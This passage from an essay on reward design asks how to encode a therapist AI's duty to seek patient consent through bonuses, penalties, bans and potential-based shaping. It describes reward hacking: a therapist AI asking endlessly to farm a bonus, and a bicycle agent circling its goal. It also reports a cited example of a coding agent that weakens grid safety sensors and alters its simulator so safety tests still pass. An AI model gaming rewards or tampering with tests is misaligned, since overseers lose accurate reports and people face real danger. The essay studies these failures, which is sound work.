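The bonus has the fault that Marklund and colleagues warn about. A recovery happens only once, but the therapist can easily repeat a request, so it earns the most reward by asking forever. The developers could limit the bonus to one request per exercise, but the therapist could then split each exercise into ten shorter ones. Marklund and colleagues expect much the same in their own example, where the provider would notice the endless short exercises and fix the problem, and the therapist might then pursue some other means that needs another fix.

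If consent is only a means to better treatment, the bonus makes the therapist pursue the means and neglect the treatment, but the bonus is also wrong if consent matters in itself. Someone who thinks surgeons must ask permission doesn't want them to ask as often as possible. A bonus for each true statement would be equally misguided, because a chatbot could earn it by listing the capitals of Europe. So the warning is a good objection to bonuses whichever view of process values is right, but it doesn't show that developers should leave process values out of the feedback.

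### Penalties and limits

The penalty doesn't build up in the same way. The therapist can avoid it completely by making one request per exercise and gains nothing from further requests.

This depends on whether the therapist can raise its score by doing more of something than anyone wants, not just on the penalty being negative. If every course lasts the same number of steps, adding a point to each step raises all the totals equally and leaves the best policy the same. A penalty for every minute without a request would also lead to endless requests.

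Penalties can instead make a system do too little. Suppose the therapist wrongly believes the patient has agreed to an exercise in one case out of ten, and each such mistake loses 60 points. A full course loses 60 points on average and gains 50, so the therapist scores best by never treating anybody. A chatbot that loses points for false statements can similarly protect its score by saying very little.

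Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found some evidence that lowering scores works better than raising them. Their method starts with a human-written reward and corrects it using comparisons between episodes. When a comparison shows that the reward ranks two episodes wrongly, the method can raise the better episode's score or lower the worse one's, and it is designed to favour lowering. Without this preference, the tomato agent learned to value the three tomato squares that an example policy had visited, and it didn't explore the squares on the other side of the grid. Lowering the score for the bad behaviour left the agent free to find something better than the example. However, the experiments were simulations with artificial evaluators, and none of the tasks involved consent.

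If consent is only instrumental, the right penalty for not asking depends on which harms the outcome score leaves out. Here the 55 points for never asking already account for lost trust, so a penalty counts that harm twice, and patients lose 5 points of improvement. If consent matters in itself, the penalty can be too small. Never asking gains 5 points over ten exercises, so any penalty above half a point per exercise is enough to make the therapist ask. But if the therapist found a way to produce 70 points of improvement without asking, it would still score 60 after a penalty of 1 point per exercise, and it would stop asking.

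A ban on unannounced exercises, like a side constraint in ethics, applies however much good an exercise would do. This is the ban's main attraction for someone who thinks consent matters in itself, but it makes the ban harder to justify than the penalty for someone who thinks consent is only a means. That person would also find the same fault in the ban as in the penalty.

As with the absolute ban on lying, any risk of a violation is too much, so a therapist that might have misunderstood the patient could never do an exercise. The developers could instead allow mistakes in up to 2% of exercises. In 1,000 exercises, the therapist could then skip permission 20 times, and training would encourage it to use all 20 where they raised its score most. It would also have to keep count. *The syntax and semantics of goals* mentions recent work on goals that keep a running total within a given range,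 which would suit this kind of limit.

### Hints that cancel out

Developers often reward progress because it speeds up learning. An agent that gets points only for a cure may have to try many things before it earns any. Marklund and colleagues cite a classic 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell on how to reward progress without changing which policies are best. The method gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the agent moves from $s$ to the next state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

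$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With no discounting, $\gamma$ is 1, so the agent gains points when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses them when it moves back.

Suppose the potential is 1 while the patient has agreed to the next exercise and 0 otherwise. The therapist gains a point when the patient agrees and loses it when the exercise ends or the patient changes his mind. Asking again after he has agreed earns nothing, because the potential doesn't change. If the potential is 0 at the end of the course, the extra rewards cancel out.

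Potential-based shaping would also have helped with a simulated bicycle that Marklund and colleagues describe. Its designers rewarded it for moving closer to its destination but not for arriving, and it learned to circle the destination at varying distances. Under this method, it would have lost points whenever it moved away, so a complete circle would have earned nothing.

This kind of shaping is the natural choice for someone who thinks consent is only a means. It gives the therapist early credit for asking for consent, which helps if asking leads to better treatment, and it can't make the therapist ask just to earn points. The outcome score still has to be right, because shaping preserves any mistake in it.

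For someone who thinks consent matters in itself, shaping fails because the extra rewards cancel out. The therapist that never asks scores 55 points with or without shaping. A therapist might ask more often early in training, but it would stop once it learned to maximize its score.

### Too much of a means, too little of an end

Rewarding a means too much and leaving out an end cause different problems. If the developers reward each request, patients receive 200 requests and their average improvement falls from 50 points to 0. Anyone who follows the patients for a few months will notice, so long-run outcomes are useful evidence in this case.

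If the developers leave consent out, average improvement rises from 50 points to 55, so the therapist looks better judged by outcomes even if consent matters in itself.

A more capable system may also make an omission more serious. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study objectives that score only outcomes. In their example, an AI coding agent manages software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent makes the safety sensors less sensitive, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A less competent agent couldn't have made these changes, which improve the score while increasing the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

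They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed outcome objective will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The main version of the proof assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, which is much too pessimistic for most human values. It also assumes that designers can't correct the objective after the agent starts work. But scoring only actions could rule out good strategies that nobody recognizes in time, such as AlphaGo's move 37. A developer who scores outcomes can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

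Designers can sometimes use comparisons to repair an omission in a reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their method on a traffic-control reward that left out vehicle speed, and it corrected the reward after one round of 361 comparisons. The artificial evaluators already preferred faster traffic, so their choices supplied the missing information. Comparisons based only on how much the therapist's patients improved contain no information about consent.
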